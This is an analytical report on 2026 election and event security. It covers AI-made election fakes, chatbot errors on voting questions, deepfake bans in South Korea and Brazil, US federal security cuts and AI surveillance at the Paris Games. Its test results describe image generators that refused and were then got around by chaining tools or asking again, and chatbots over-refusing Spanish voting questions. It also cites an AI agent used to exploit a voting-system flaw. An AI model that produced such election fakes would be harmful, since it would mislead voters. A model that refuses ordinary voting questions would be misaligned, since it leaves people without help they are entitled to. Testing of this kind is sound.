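| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on postal voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fakes | Little change |

Gemini's result seems inconsistent with the extra protections Google had announced a month earlier. Google may not have finished introducing them, or they may have covered other kinds of requests. A voter who sees the image in a group chat cannot tell from an invisible watermark that it was made with AI.

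The tests also showed how a safeguard can fail without the company removing it. In the spring, one version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo, offered one with a "fictional" watermark instead, and then refused to remove the watermark. The faster version removed it on request. OpenAI had closed this gap by October. When asked for a picture of ballot tampering, Runway, another generator, drew the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. The testers uploaded that picture to Gemini, which replaced the mail with ballots when asked.

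OpenAI's improvement applied only to a narrow category of pictures. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center had mostly asked for scenes of fraud, while NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, asked for pictures about named politicians. OpenAI's cartoon rule covers election interference and discouraging people from voting. It doesn't cover a fake that embarrasses a candidate, although OpenAI's general ban on deceptive use could still apply.

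OpenAI seems to have become more permissive about pictures of candidates since 2024. ChatGPT's rules then prohibited images of political figures, and ChatGPT refused to draw someone stuffing a ballot drop box, according to Michigan Public (2024). Other generators were already less strict. *Fake Image Factories*, a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that four popular image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of tests.

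None of these tests measures how many fakes the companies kept out of circulation. By 26 October NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, but its count included claims made without AI. To measure the effect of OpenAI's rule, researchers would need to know which tool produced each fake and how many people used another tool after ChatGPT refused them.

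### Seven chatbots on how to vote

The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. The researchers asked the services common questions, drawn from Google's autocomplete suggestions, about 63 close races. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics in an October sample contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9%, the error could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

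The results varied widely between companies. Claude was wrong or out of date in a third of its voting answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. If all seven services gave about the same number of answers, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have lost the chance to vote.

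Suppose a million voters asked a chatbot questions like those in the test. About 59,000 would get a potentially harmful answer. If one in fifty of them acted on it without checking, 1,180 people might fail to vote, about as many as the late fake in the earlier example would have persuaded if no correction had arrived. But a chatbot's errors affect supporters of every party, so they would change the margin between candidates much less than a fake aimed at one side would.

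The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported these findings for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races for three imaginary voters, a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five refused at first. When the voter claimed to be in a hurry or asked again, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent.

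Bot Mutiny summarised the companies' replies. OpenAI said NPR's experiment set out to produce a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts, and that some safeguards may have been inactive in the larger test. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Meta cited more than $30 billion of spending on safety and security over a decade, but that figure gives little information about Meta AI's answers. SpaceX did not respond.

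OpenAI's objection has some merit. In Anthropic's September sample, people asked whom or what to vote for in only 0.01% of American conversations, or about one in fifty of those about elections. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) later found that users were much more likely to want help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. NPR's test included races for the state senate and assembly, which also get little news coverage. By election day, the share of American conversations that were about elections had also grown about tenfold, to more than 5%.

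### Why do company tests and outside tests disagree?

Anthropic's near-perfect scores and Claude's high error rate in October can both be right, because the tests asked different things.

| Test | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 600 prompts | Whether Claude refused harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones | 99.8% and 100% appropriate |
| Anthropic, more than 600 questions about the midterms | Whether Claude searched the web | 92% and 95% did |
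| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, voting logistics | Whether stated facts were right and current | About a third of Claude's answers were not |
| Ahmed, false election claims | Whether six chatbots endorsed them | None did |

A chatbot that answers election questions and searches the web can still give the wrong deadline, for example by using last year's page or another state's. In the Brennan Center's results, all six chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about rigged machines and mass fraud, but some made factual mistakes while doing so. Claude, for instance, firmly denied that one bribed worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

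Chatbots also did fairly well against foreign propaganda. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One researcher told NPR that a teacher would be delighted if students did as well with an ordinary search engine. A well-known falsehood usually has a published rebuttal that a chatbot can find, but the rules for one county may appear on only one official page.

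A chatbot's answers can also depend on how testers reach it. Part of the seven-chatbot study used Claude's developer interface, which lets other software send questions straight to the model. Such a test can miss the standing instructions and voting banner that Anthropic adds on its public website. Researchers who tested five models this way in early 2024 acknowledged the same problem, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers*.

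Innovating for the Public Good told NPR that it had compared Claude's answers on the website with those from the developer interface and found them similar. If so, safeguards missing from the developer interface explain little of the error rate. Even if the website was more accurate, errors through the developer interface would matter because other companies use it to build services for the public.

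Timing may be a better explanation. The researchers collected the answers in October and published on the 26th, while Anthropic was adding official state data only later that month, so many of Claude's errors probably came before the data meant to prevent them. Nobody can tell how much the new data helped without asking the same questions again.

Answers can also depend on who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes work by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers, who thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. If answers do vary by user, a company and an outside tester could ask the same question on the same day and get different results.

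Chatbots have probably become more accurate since 2024. In the test that year, expert raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate, and Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that one model had said Californians could vote by text message. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so their results can't be read as a fall from 50% to 14%. The practical advice for voters is still to use a chatbot to find the election office's page and to take the deadline from that page.

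### What do refusals cost?

A company could avoid many of these errors and fakes by refusing more requests, but it would also turn away people with good reasons to ask. In the month before the 2024 election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates, according to Greene et al. (2025). Many of those requests may have been for jokes, since many political deepfakes are satire, so the figure may overstate how many deceptive images the refusals prevented.

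Cartoons are a reasonable compromise for satire, which rarely depends on the audience mistaking a picture for a photograph. OpenAI said it chose them over refusals partly to leave room for illustration and social commentary. The rule is more limiting for someone who needs realism, such as an election official preparing a training exercise on deepfakes. That official can still film a staged scene with colleagues, so the loss is small compared with the benefit on election day.

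Refusing to answer questions about voting is more harmful. For Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the seven-chatbot study also included some of its questions in Spanish. The chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of the Spanish questions on voting, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A refusal does less harm if it links to the right office and the voter can read the linked page.

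Companies also have political reasons not to refuse questions about politics. Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusing to discuss certain political topics as bias when they evaluate a model. He questions whether it is, and a chatbot that refuses supporters of every party equally is unhelpful rather than partisan. But conservatives had accused AI companies of suppressing their views, which gave the companies a reason to answer more political questions while others were asking for stricter limits.

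### Switching a function off for an exam

Chinese companies have used a blunter measure for another scheduled event, the national university entrance exam (gaokao). More than 13 million students took it in June 2025. Bloomberg reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours so that nobody could photograph a question and get an answer. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photographs but refused to help with test papers.

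If a company suspends the whole function, it doesn't have to guess why each person wants to use it. This also inconveniences people who aren't cheating, such as a tourist trying to translate a menu, but only for a few hours on a few days. It is unclear how much cheating the suspension prevented, because exam halls already ban phones and search candidates for them.

An election is harder to protect this way because early voting lasts for weeks, and journalists, campaigns and satirists have legitimate uses for an image generator throughout. A company could still block realistic pictures of polling places for the last day or two without disrupting much legitimate use, but people could switch to another company's generator. Several large Chinese companies acted at the same time, which made it harder for a student to switch to another app. When the Brennan Center repeated its tests less than two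 weeks before the midterms, a person who got a cartoon from ChatGPT could still get a realistic fake from another company's generator.

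## What can laws and joint operations do in the final weeks?

A law can bind every campaign, supporter and platform at once, which one company's safeguards cannot do. South Korea bans realistic AI-made campaign material for 90 days before a vote, and its officials asked for more than 10,000 posts to be removed before each of the last two elections. But the ban also covers material that deceives nobody. In California, a federal judge struck down a law aimed only at deceptive material because it still restricted too much speech.

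Governments and organisers can also prepare for an election or event by bringing analysts, police and technicians together, as they did for the Winter Olympics and the World Cup in 2026. The US government ran such an operation for elections until 2025, when it withdrew from most of the work. The midterms of November 2026 were calm, which is weak evidence that the withdrawal did no harm.

### Temporary bans

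The case for a temporary ban is that a fake does the most harm when nobody has time to correct it. For the rest of the year, only the ordinary law limits what people can publish.

| Place | When the rule applies | What it bans | Does a label make it legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 90 days before the vote | Realistic AI-made sound, images or video used for campaigning | No |
| Brazil | 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after | New AI-made or AI-altered material showing a candidate or public figure | No |
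| Texas | 30 days before | Deepfake video meant to harm a candidate or sway the result | No |
| California, 2019 law | 60 days before | Deceptive media about a candidate, spread with malice | Yes |
| California, 2024 law, since struck down | 120 days before and, for some material, 60 days after | Deceptive media about candidates, election officials or voting equipment | Only for parody and candidates' fakes of themselves |

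Brazil's Superior Electoral Court writes campaign rules and judges disputes about them. In February 2024 it banned deepfakes in campaigns at any time of year and required labels on other AI-made material. Its rules for the October 2026 election added the 72-hour ban, which applies even to labelled material. This short window suits Brazil because everyone there votes on the same day. In the United States, a 72-hour ban would start too late to protect the many people who vote early.

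The Brazilian court has also set the shortest deadlines for removal. Before the 2022 presidential run-off, it gave platforms two hours to take down false election content after an order, and one hour from two days before the vote until three days after. Fines started at 100,000 reais for each hour of delay, and the court's president could extend an order to identical copies without a new case. These deadlines are short enough for removals to matter on election day, but the rules give one court great power over political speech and leave platforms little time to object to a mistaken order.

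### South Korea's ban in practice

South Korean lawmakers first planned to allow AI-made campaign material as long as it carried a label. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) describes how they chose a ban instead after committee member Jang Dong-hyeok argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse. They took the ban's 90-day length from an existing rule that stops members of parliament from publishing reports on their work before a general election, rather than basing it on how long it takes to correct a fake.

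A South Korean law passed in December 2023 forbids anyone to make, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-made sounds, images or videos that are "difficult to distinguish from reality" for campaign purposes in the 90 days before an election. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Outside that period, such material is legal if it is clearly labelled.

South Korea's National Election Commission requested the deletion of 388 deepfakes before the 2024 general election and 10,510 before the 2025 presidential election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. Ahead of the local elections on 3 June 2026, it had made 8,832 requests by 20 May. By 28 May the total had passed 10,300, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*, an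 average of more than 180 new requests a day.

People kept posting deepfakes despite the ban, but we cannot tell from these figures how many more there would have been without it. The 27-fold rise between 2024 and 2025 may also be partly due to the commission searching more actively. By the 2026 campaign it had a 440-member team working on false information and defamation, and it used a detection program called Aegis, developed with the National Forensic Service. One official said staff increasingly depended on the program because they could no longer recognise many fakes by eye. Detectors make mistakes, so some of the deleted posts may have been genuine.

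Few people faced punishment. By 20 May 2026, the commission had filed two criminal complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings, or about one action for every 250 deletion requests. A year earlier, five days before the presidential vote, it had filed a complaint against three people, including YouTubers, over fake images of candidates in prison uniforms (Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*). MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) reported fines of five million won each for two other people.

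It is harder to establish how quickly the posts came down. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* gives figures for all illegal election posts, including many that had nothing to do with AI. Officials detected 251,379 posts over four elections between 2022 and 2025, and 11,105, or about 4%, were still online despite deletion requests. Some had been up for nearly four years. Foreign platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube were the slowest to act. The 96% removal rate counts a post as removed even if it was deleted a week after the vote.

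Officials also have trouble finding fakes in group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. In May 2026, an AI-made picture showed a man who resembled the candidate Cho Kuk carrying shopping through a market. It had thousands of views before people learned it was fake. Cho's campaign said it had not made the picture.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of the ban object that it treats a deepfake that does little harm, such as a picture of a politician buying groceries, like a faked confession. The digital-rights group Open Net Korea set out its challenge to the law in October 2025 in *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025). The ban applies regardless of whether the material is true, whether the person shown agreed to it or whether it is labelled. It can therefore cover satire, a reconstruction of a real event that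 nobody filmed, or an artificial face used by a voter who fears reprisals for campaigning openly.

Open Net also argues that the ban is unnecessary, because South Korea already punishes people who publish false facts about an election. A case from Ulsan supports this. In February 2026 the commission filed a complaint against Park Seong-jin, who was seeking to become a district mayor, over a fake news report in which *Time* magazine appeared to endorse him. He withdrew two weeks later. The 90-day period did not begin until early March, so officials could act against a serious fake without the ban. But a false endorsement is harder to remove in the last week of a campaign, when a prosecution may not begin until after the vote.

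The same kind of argument has already succeeded in California. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad with a synthetic copy of her voice, sued on the day the governor signed the 2024 law. The law let anyone who received deceptive election material sue its distributor. On 2 October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of it, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck it down in August 2025.

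The US Constitution protects much false political speech, so California had to show that its law restricted no more speech than necessary. Mendez found that it restricted much more. The law covered material that was merely likely to harm a candidate's prospects, and it required parody to carry a label so large that Kohls said it would fill his whole screen. People already had other remedies, such as suing for defamation or answering a fake with their own speech.

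Mendez also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report. He reasoned that Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The law would have been little help with late fakes anyway. If someone had reported a fake on the Saturday evening before an election, the platform could have lawfully left it up until the polls were closing on Tuesday.

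Defenders of narrow bans reply that answering a fake with more speech takes time, and there isn't enough time if the fake is released on the eve of a vote. This is a good argument for a short ban but a poor one for a ban of 90 or 120 days, because if a fake came out three months before the vote, even slow fact-checkers could answer it long before anyone cast a ballot.

A law is also easier to defend if it covers only false statements about how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the US Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a ban could cover a fake notice that a polling place has closed, which a judge could check with one phone call, but it would not cover a fake private conversation like the Slovak one, which would take longer to check.

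### Who sat together at the World Cup

Even a well-written ban depends on someone noticing the fake and telling the right person. During the 39 days of the 2026 World Cup, analysts from the Center for Internet Security worked in FIFA's security and intelligence centre and in one host city's intelligence command centre. According to the organisation's *Securing FIFA World Cup 2026 With a Collective Defense Approach*, they sent alerts around the clock and a weekly threat review to recipients including organisers, broadcasters, host cities, police, and the state and local governments in its information-sharing network.

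The analysts also used work by outside partners. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, looked for violent threats online, and the company Blackbird.AI tracked false or hostile stories about the tournament. A city police force would have struggled to assemble this range of specialists for six weeks.

| What the analysts reported | What followed |
|---|---|
| Pro-jihadist language linked to a host city's social media account | They alerted stadium security and federal police |
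| Death threats against fans | Police increased security at the venue |
| Activity during the final by a group that makes hoax emergency calls | Organisations responsible for safety adjusted their security |
| Possible neo-Nazi activity in a host city | Police assessed the threat |
| A deepfake video styled as a live broadcast from a match, calling the tournament the "War Cup" | No action reported |
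| A website imitating a sponsor | No action reported |

Every alert with a reported response concerned people's physical safety. This is partly because police can respond to a death threat in obvious ways, such as sending more officers to the gate, while nobody at a stadium can remove a video from a social network. The analysts linked the deepfake to an account that earlier assessments had connected to Russian influence operations. Doing nothing about the deepfake may have been the right decision, because drawing attention to it might only have given it a larger audience.

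The center, which sells security services to governments, wrote this account of its own work. It does not say how many alerts were false alarms or whether any of the threatened violence would have taken place. Still, the responses are specific enough to show why it helps to have analysts in the room, since during the final there would have been no time to work out which police commander needed to know about a hoax call.

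### Italy's command centre

The organisers of the Milano Cortina Olympics had the people watching for attacks work alongside the people who could repair the systems. Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency spent about a year monitoring criminal forums before the Games, according to Reuters' *Inside Italy's cyber command as it braces for AI-driven threats* (2026). The agency assigned about 20 of its roughly 100 operational specialists to Olympic intelligence in Rome, where they kept in constant contact with teams at the venues.

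Another ten senior experts were to move to Milan on 4 February, two days before the opening. They joined a Technology Operations Centre with nearly 100 specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte and some 300 people from the organising committee and its technology suppliers. Only about one in 40 people there worked for the agency. Its role was to supply warnings, which the organisers and their contractors could act on without first asking a distant supplier for access.

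Gianluca Galasso, who directs the agency's cyber operations, expected attackers to use AI agents and to choose visible targets such as video streams, websites and ticket sales. Italian staff had also helped the French authorities during the Paris Games, so some of them already had experience of an Olympic operation.

An election is much harder to organise this way. FIFA and an Olympic committee each have a headquarters where analysts can sit, but thousands of separate offices run an American election. If a county in New Jersey notices someone probing its network from a suspicious address, a county in Virginia can block the same address only if somebody passes on the warning. American election offices therefore need a permanent network for sharing warnings more than they need a single room.

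### What the US government cut

The federal government helped build such a network after Russian hackers probed state election systems in 2016. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, paid for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), which the Center for Internet Security runs. EI-ISAC gave election offices free threat alerts and software that blocks malicious websites. In 2023 and 2024, CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments for local election offices, according to *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026).

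| Federal support until 2024 | What happened in 2025 and 2026 | What states used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Free alerts and security tools from EI-ISAC | CISA stopped the funding in March 2025 | Paid memberships, with patchy coverage across 44 states |
| Security tests and practice exercises | CISA cut or suspended most of the election work | Private firms, state IT staff and exercises that states ran themselves |
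| Election advisers in CISA's ten regions | The administration forced them out | Former CISA staff, now working for states, companies and non-profits |
| Offices tracking foreign influence at the FBI and the national intelligence directorate | The administration closed them | Nothing equivalent |
| Regular intelligence briefings | Officials in several states said these had stopped | Nothing equivalent |

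States replaced what they could of the federal election security support they had lost. West Virginia hired a former CISA official as its chief information officer, and Iowa's staff had learned from CISA how to run practice exercises and teach others to run them. Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez found in *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted* that officials of both parties were confident they had secured their own systems. Former CISA specialists set up the Election Security Exchange, which sends out free threat analysis. But about two dozen states ban private funding of elections, and some of those laws prevent election offices from accepting free help from private organisations.

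States cannot buy secret intelligence about foreign governments. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, told NOTUS that his office received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026. In 2020, CISA and the intelligence agencies identified an Iranian attempt to influence the election, and CISA helped explain it to election officials in terms they could act on. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that federal ties with both states and industry were weakening.

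President Trump and many Republicans in Congress defended the cuts by arguing that CISA was helping to suppress lawful speech when it tracked false claims about elections. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, told NOTUS that the agency's growing budget had hidden "censorship, branding, and electioneering". That argument could justify ending the work on misinformation, but it does not explain why CISA also stopped paying for software that blocks malicious websites.

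Some officials no longer wanted CISA's help. When hackers broke into an Arizona election website in June 2025 and replaced candidates' photographs with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes delayed telling the agency because his office had lost confidence that it would "collaborate in good faith". Mannix (2026) reported in *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* that political appointees had asked CISA to secretly obtain a voting machine, hack it and give the findings to the White House without telling the manufacturer. CISA's staff said this was impossible, and the appointees eventually dropped the idea. One former official feared that the White House wanted grounds for rejecting a result it disliked.

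In July 2026 the administration began to rebuild some of what it had cut. CISA moved remaining staff into new liaison posts and said it would protect the midterms with a security mechanism it had used at the World Cup. In August, with the election 85 days away, CISA invited state officials to a conference call, one of its first broad efforts to reach them (Landers and Adams, in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*).

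CISA had promised a public plan within 30 days of a memo dated 17 July. The plan appeared on 24 September, 40 days before the election and five days after the deadline for sending ballots to military and overseas voters. It offered free scanning, security tests and exercises (Coker, 2026: *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms*), but did not mention the EI-ISAC network. Congress had told the administration in April to keep supporting that network. By early September, CISA had not passed on any of the money, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Padilla (2026).

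Most of this help came too late to use. A county that learns of a weakness in late September has to find money, hire a contractor and test the repair while already printing and mailing ballots. Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, called the plan "too late" in July, before CISA published it.

### Does a quiet election day show that the cuts did no harm?

One calm election is weak evidence that cuts to federal support did no harm, because serious attacks are rare even when defences are poor. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of a seriously disruptive attack was 10% with full federal support and 20% without it. Even though the cuts had doubled the risk, there would still be an 80% chance of a quiet election day. Someone who initially thought the cuts were equally likely to have doubled the risk or made no difference should, after a quiet day, lower the probability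 that they doubled it only from 50% to 47%.

States were also still benefiting from the almost ten years their staff had spent training with CISA. One person who works with election officials told Sneed and colleagues they were "happy it's now and not a few years ago". That training will become less useful as staff leave and attackers change their methods, so the cuts may matter more in 2028 than in 2026.

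The results also helped keep things calm. Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized*, noted that decisive margins left little room to challenge the outcome. Fewer people have a reason to spread a false story about a broken scanner when a race isn't close. A contest decided by a few hundred votes would have tested the remaining network much harder.

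Some effects of the federal cuts did not depend on whether anyone attacked. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75% of local election officials said their state or local government had given them no extra resources to make up for the cuts. Only 6% said the state and local response had fully replaced what they lost, according to Norden. Small offices that could not pay for EI-ISAC went without its alerts on election day.

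A better test would compare offices that kept their membership with similar ones that lost it. Researchers could measure how long each took to notice the same suspicious activity, and how many had blocked an attacker's address before the attacker used it against them. This would give useful results even in a year without a major attack, but the offices with the weakest monitoring would have the fewest records.

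## Which defensive uses of AI have worked at events?

The federal cuts left American election offices with fewer free security tests in 2026, and AI companies offered tools that could do some of the same work. The companies' announcements do not show whether the tools made the midterms safer. Much better evidence exists on the AI video surveillance that France tried around the 2024 Paris Games. The software was good at detecting people in forbidden areas but poor at recognising abandoned bags, fires and falls, and it made little difference to the security of the Games.

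It helps to judge any such tool by whether anyone has tested it under event conditions, with real crowds, bad weather and busy staff; whether a person checks its output before anyone acts on it; and whether the event could go ahead if it failed. Testing under event conditions matters because deepfake detectors, for instance, do much worse on clips from social media than in the laboratory.

### Finding software flaws before an election

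OpenAI's first offer, in May 2026, let registered makers of voting systems use two of its security products, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026). Codex Security searches a program's code for weaknesses, tests whether each one is real and helps engineers repair it. The other product gives vetted specialists access to more powerful models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* reported that the company was also briefing the national associations of state election officials. By 20 October, OpenAI had offered free access to state election authorities too, under a programme called Daybreak.

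Google launched a similar programme, Fairwind, on 2 September, two months before the midterms. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes a security-focused Gemini model that works with a tool called CodeMender to write and check fixes. Google says this takes minutes, compared with weeks by hand. More than 650 organisations had joined, and each had to allow access only to its own security staff. A week later, Richardson listed Fairwind among the free tools for election officials, campaigns and journalists.

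None of these announcements includes how many flaws election offices or manufacturers found, or how many they repaired before 3 November. A possible benchmark is the human testing described in HackerOne's *Securing Our Elections Through Vulnerability Testing and Disclosure*, in which security researchers examined products from three election technology manufacturers and submitted 21 reports in 48 hours. An AI tool that found as many serious flaws at lower cost would be valuable, but counting reports is not enough to judge one, because some may concern harmless faults.

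AI can find software flaws, as the record number of patches in the summer of 2026 suggests, but in elections the harder part may be getting the repairs installed. Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerability in a Voting System* (2026) describes how someone used an AI coding agent to exploit a voting-system flaw that researchers had already published. A reader's comment on the site said the flaw endangered ballot secrecy and that such flaws can go unrepaired for years. If so, using AI to find the flaw again would not have helped, and the agent made it easier to exploit.

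Many states allow only certified voting software, so a manufacturer may have a patch ready within minutes but still have to wait for a laboratory or state officials to review it and for local offices to install it. *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI* advised officials and vendors to watch closely for patches and keep their software as up to date as possible, on the assumption that attackers would have powerful AI models during the 2026 campaign.

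Using AI to find flaws is low-risk if it starts early, because engineers can review each repair before installing it and officials can still hold the election if the AI finds nothing. But the companies have not yet shown what it achieved on real election systems.

### Filtering traffic and sorting alerts

During an event, defenders can use software to separate hostile traffic from real visitors. Google's Project Shield does this free for election websites, and Richardson says it also helps them cope with surges of legitimate visitors. The filter immediately allows or blocks each request to the website. Staff cannot check these decisions one by one, so they need a way to loosen the filter if it starts blocking voters.

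Google does not say how many attacks the service stopped, how many real visitors it turned away, or how much of the filtering relies on AI. Washington State's defence of its drop box map shows that officials can keep a website running through an attack on election day, but not how much AI helped. The vote could still go ahead if the filter failed.

Security teams at large events would also struggle without software to sort alerts. At the Paris Games, Eviden logged far more events than people could have read, and opened about one incident ticket for every 59 million. But ordinary fixed rules can discard most routine entries, so the ratio does not measure how much AI helped. It also leaves out any attacks that the software wrongly discarded. To measure how often that happens, a team could stage harmless test attacks during a rehearsal and count how many reach an analyst.

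### How the Paris cameras worked

France authorised its video surveillance trial in a law of 19 May 2023, passed for the Games. Until 31 March 2025, police and transport operators could use AI to analyse live camera footage, but only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The law banned facial recognition and other biometric identification. An alert could not by itself justify a decision about anyone.

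A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, and each authorisation could last at most a month. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the trial in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), on the condition that a prefect end an authorisation immediately once the reasons for it no longer apply.

Before each event, technicians marked zones on each camera's picture and set conditions for an alert, such as more than five people per square metre. When the live footage met those conditions, the software sent an operator the camera's location, the time and the type of event detected. It did not mark the part of the picture that had triggered the alert. The operator looked at the footage, checked nearby cameras if necessary, and decided whether to send someone.

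The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) is the official evaluation of the trial. The committee included members of parliament, independent experts and representatives of the organisations using the software: the Paris police, the national railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. These organisations used it at 33 events between April and December 2024, with about 800 cameras at the trial's peak. The contracts had cost about €880,000 by early January 2025.

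### What the software recognised

A government decree allowed the software to look for eight types of event. The table gives the main counts and the committee's judgement of how well the technology performed.

| Type of event | Where | Alerts | False alerts | Committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 21% | Satisfactory |
| | SNCF, six events | 893 | 26% | |
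| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0% | Satisfactory |
| Too many people in one place | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 12% | Satisfactory |
| | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 10% | |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0% | Uncertain |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 78% | Uneven |
| | SNCF, six events | 629 | 67% | |
| Weapon | Cannes | No count | No count | Uneven |
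| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 43% | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Paris police and Cannes | No count | No count | Very unsatisfactory |

The software worked best on simple tasks, such as detecting a person inside a marked zone. Even then, the camera angle could make someone on a platform appear to be on the tracks. At the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, moving branches, animals and insects set off many false alerts.

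Abandoned bags were much harder to detect, because the software had to determine whether an object belonged to anyone nearby. It flagged benches, cleaning machines, puddles and people who were sitting still, particularly homeless people. Of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, 168 were false. Another 81 correctly identified unattended objects, but the objects were cleaning equipment. SNCF considered the remaining 21 alerts, or 8%, relevant.

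The software confused flames with car lights, illuminated signs and sunlight reflected in fountains. It also could not reliably tell whether someone had fallen or chosen to lie down. In Cannes, it once identified the pavement as a person on the ground.

Only Cannes tested weapon detection. During the film festival in May 2024, people who stretched out an arm or scratched their nose set off false alerts, while the software missed some of the guns police officers were carrying. After technicians improved the camera positions and settings, the software detected soldiers' weapons at the Christmas market, as well as a blunt sword someone had won at a funfair stall.

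These percentages cover only the alerts the software produced. The events it missed are much harder to count, because someone would have to watch all the footage to find them. Operators had also set some alert thresholds high to avoid getting too many alerts. RATP got no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics, which could mean that crowds moved calmly or that its settings would have missed a dangerous surge.

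RATP considered testing crowd detection with its own staff in a closed station, but decided against it because it was unsure the law allowed this. The test could have shown how many staged surges the software missed. Each organisation also defined false alerts in its own way, so the percentages are better for comparing types of event than for comparing organisations.

### Did the alerts help anyone?

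Few alerts led to action. RATP's operators received about 2,100 during the Olympics and passed 14 to the security control centre. In Cannes, the software produced 37,194 alerts during the festival. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene.

The Comité d'évaluation looked for interventions in dangerous situations that staff would not have noticed without AI. It found only one by the Paris police, who responded to an intruder at Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF reported three during the Olympics, all for people in forbidden areas, and one during the Paralympics, when staff cordoned off an abandoned object at the Gare du Nord and brought in a dog team.

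The committee argues that this small number understates the software's value, because operators may prevent an incident by checking an alert. That is reasonable, but nobody counted the incidents prevented this way. The clearest benefit was at Vaires-sur-Marne, where the cameras covered a large area across the river that had no permanent patrols. Officers on bicycles could reach it quickly, and the police used drones to check alerts. The software is most useful in places like this, where there are too few people to watch the whole area but enough nearby to respond.

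Most Olympic venues, by contrast, had so many police, soldiers, guards and volunteers that someone would probably have noticed a problem before an operator saw an alert. At one stadium, the police pointed an AI camera at a side entrance that officers were already guarding. SNCF did not use the software at stations near the Stade de France because it had plenty of staff there.

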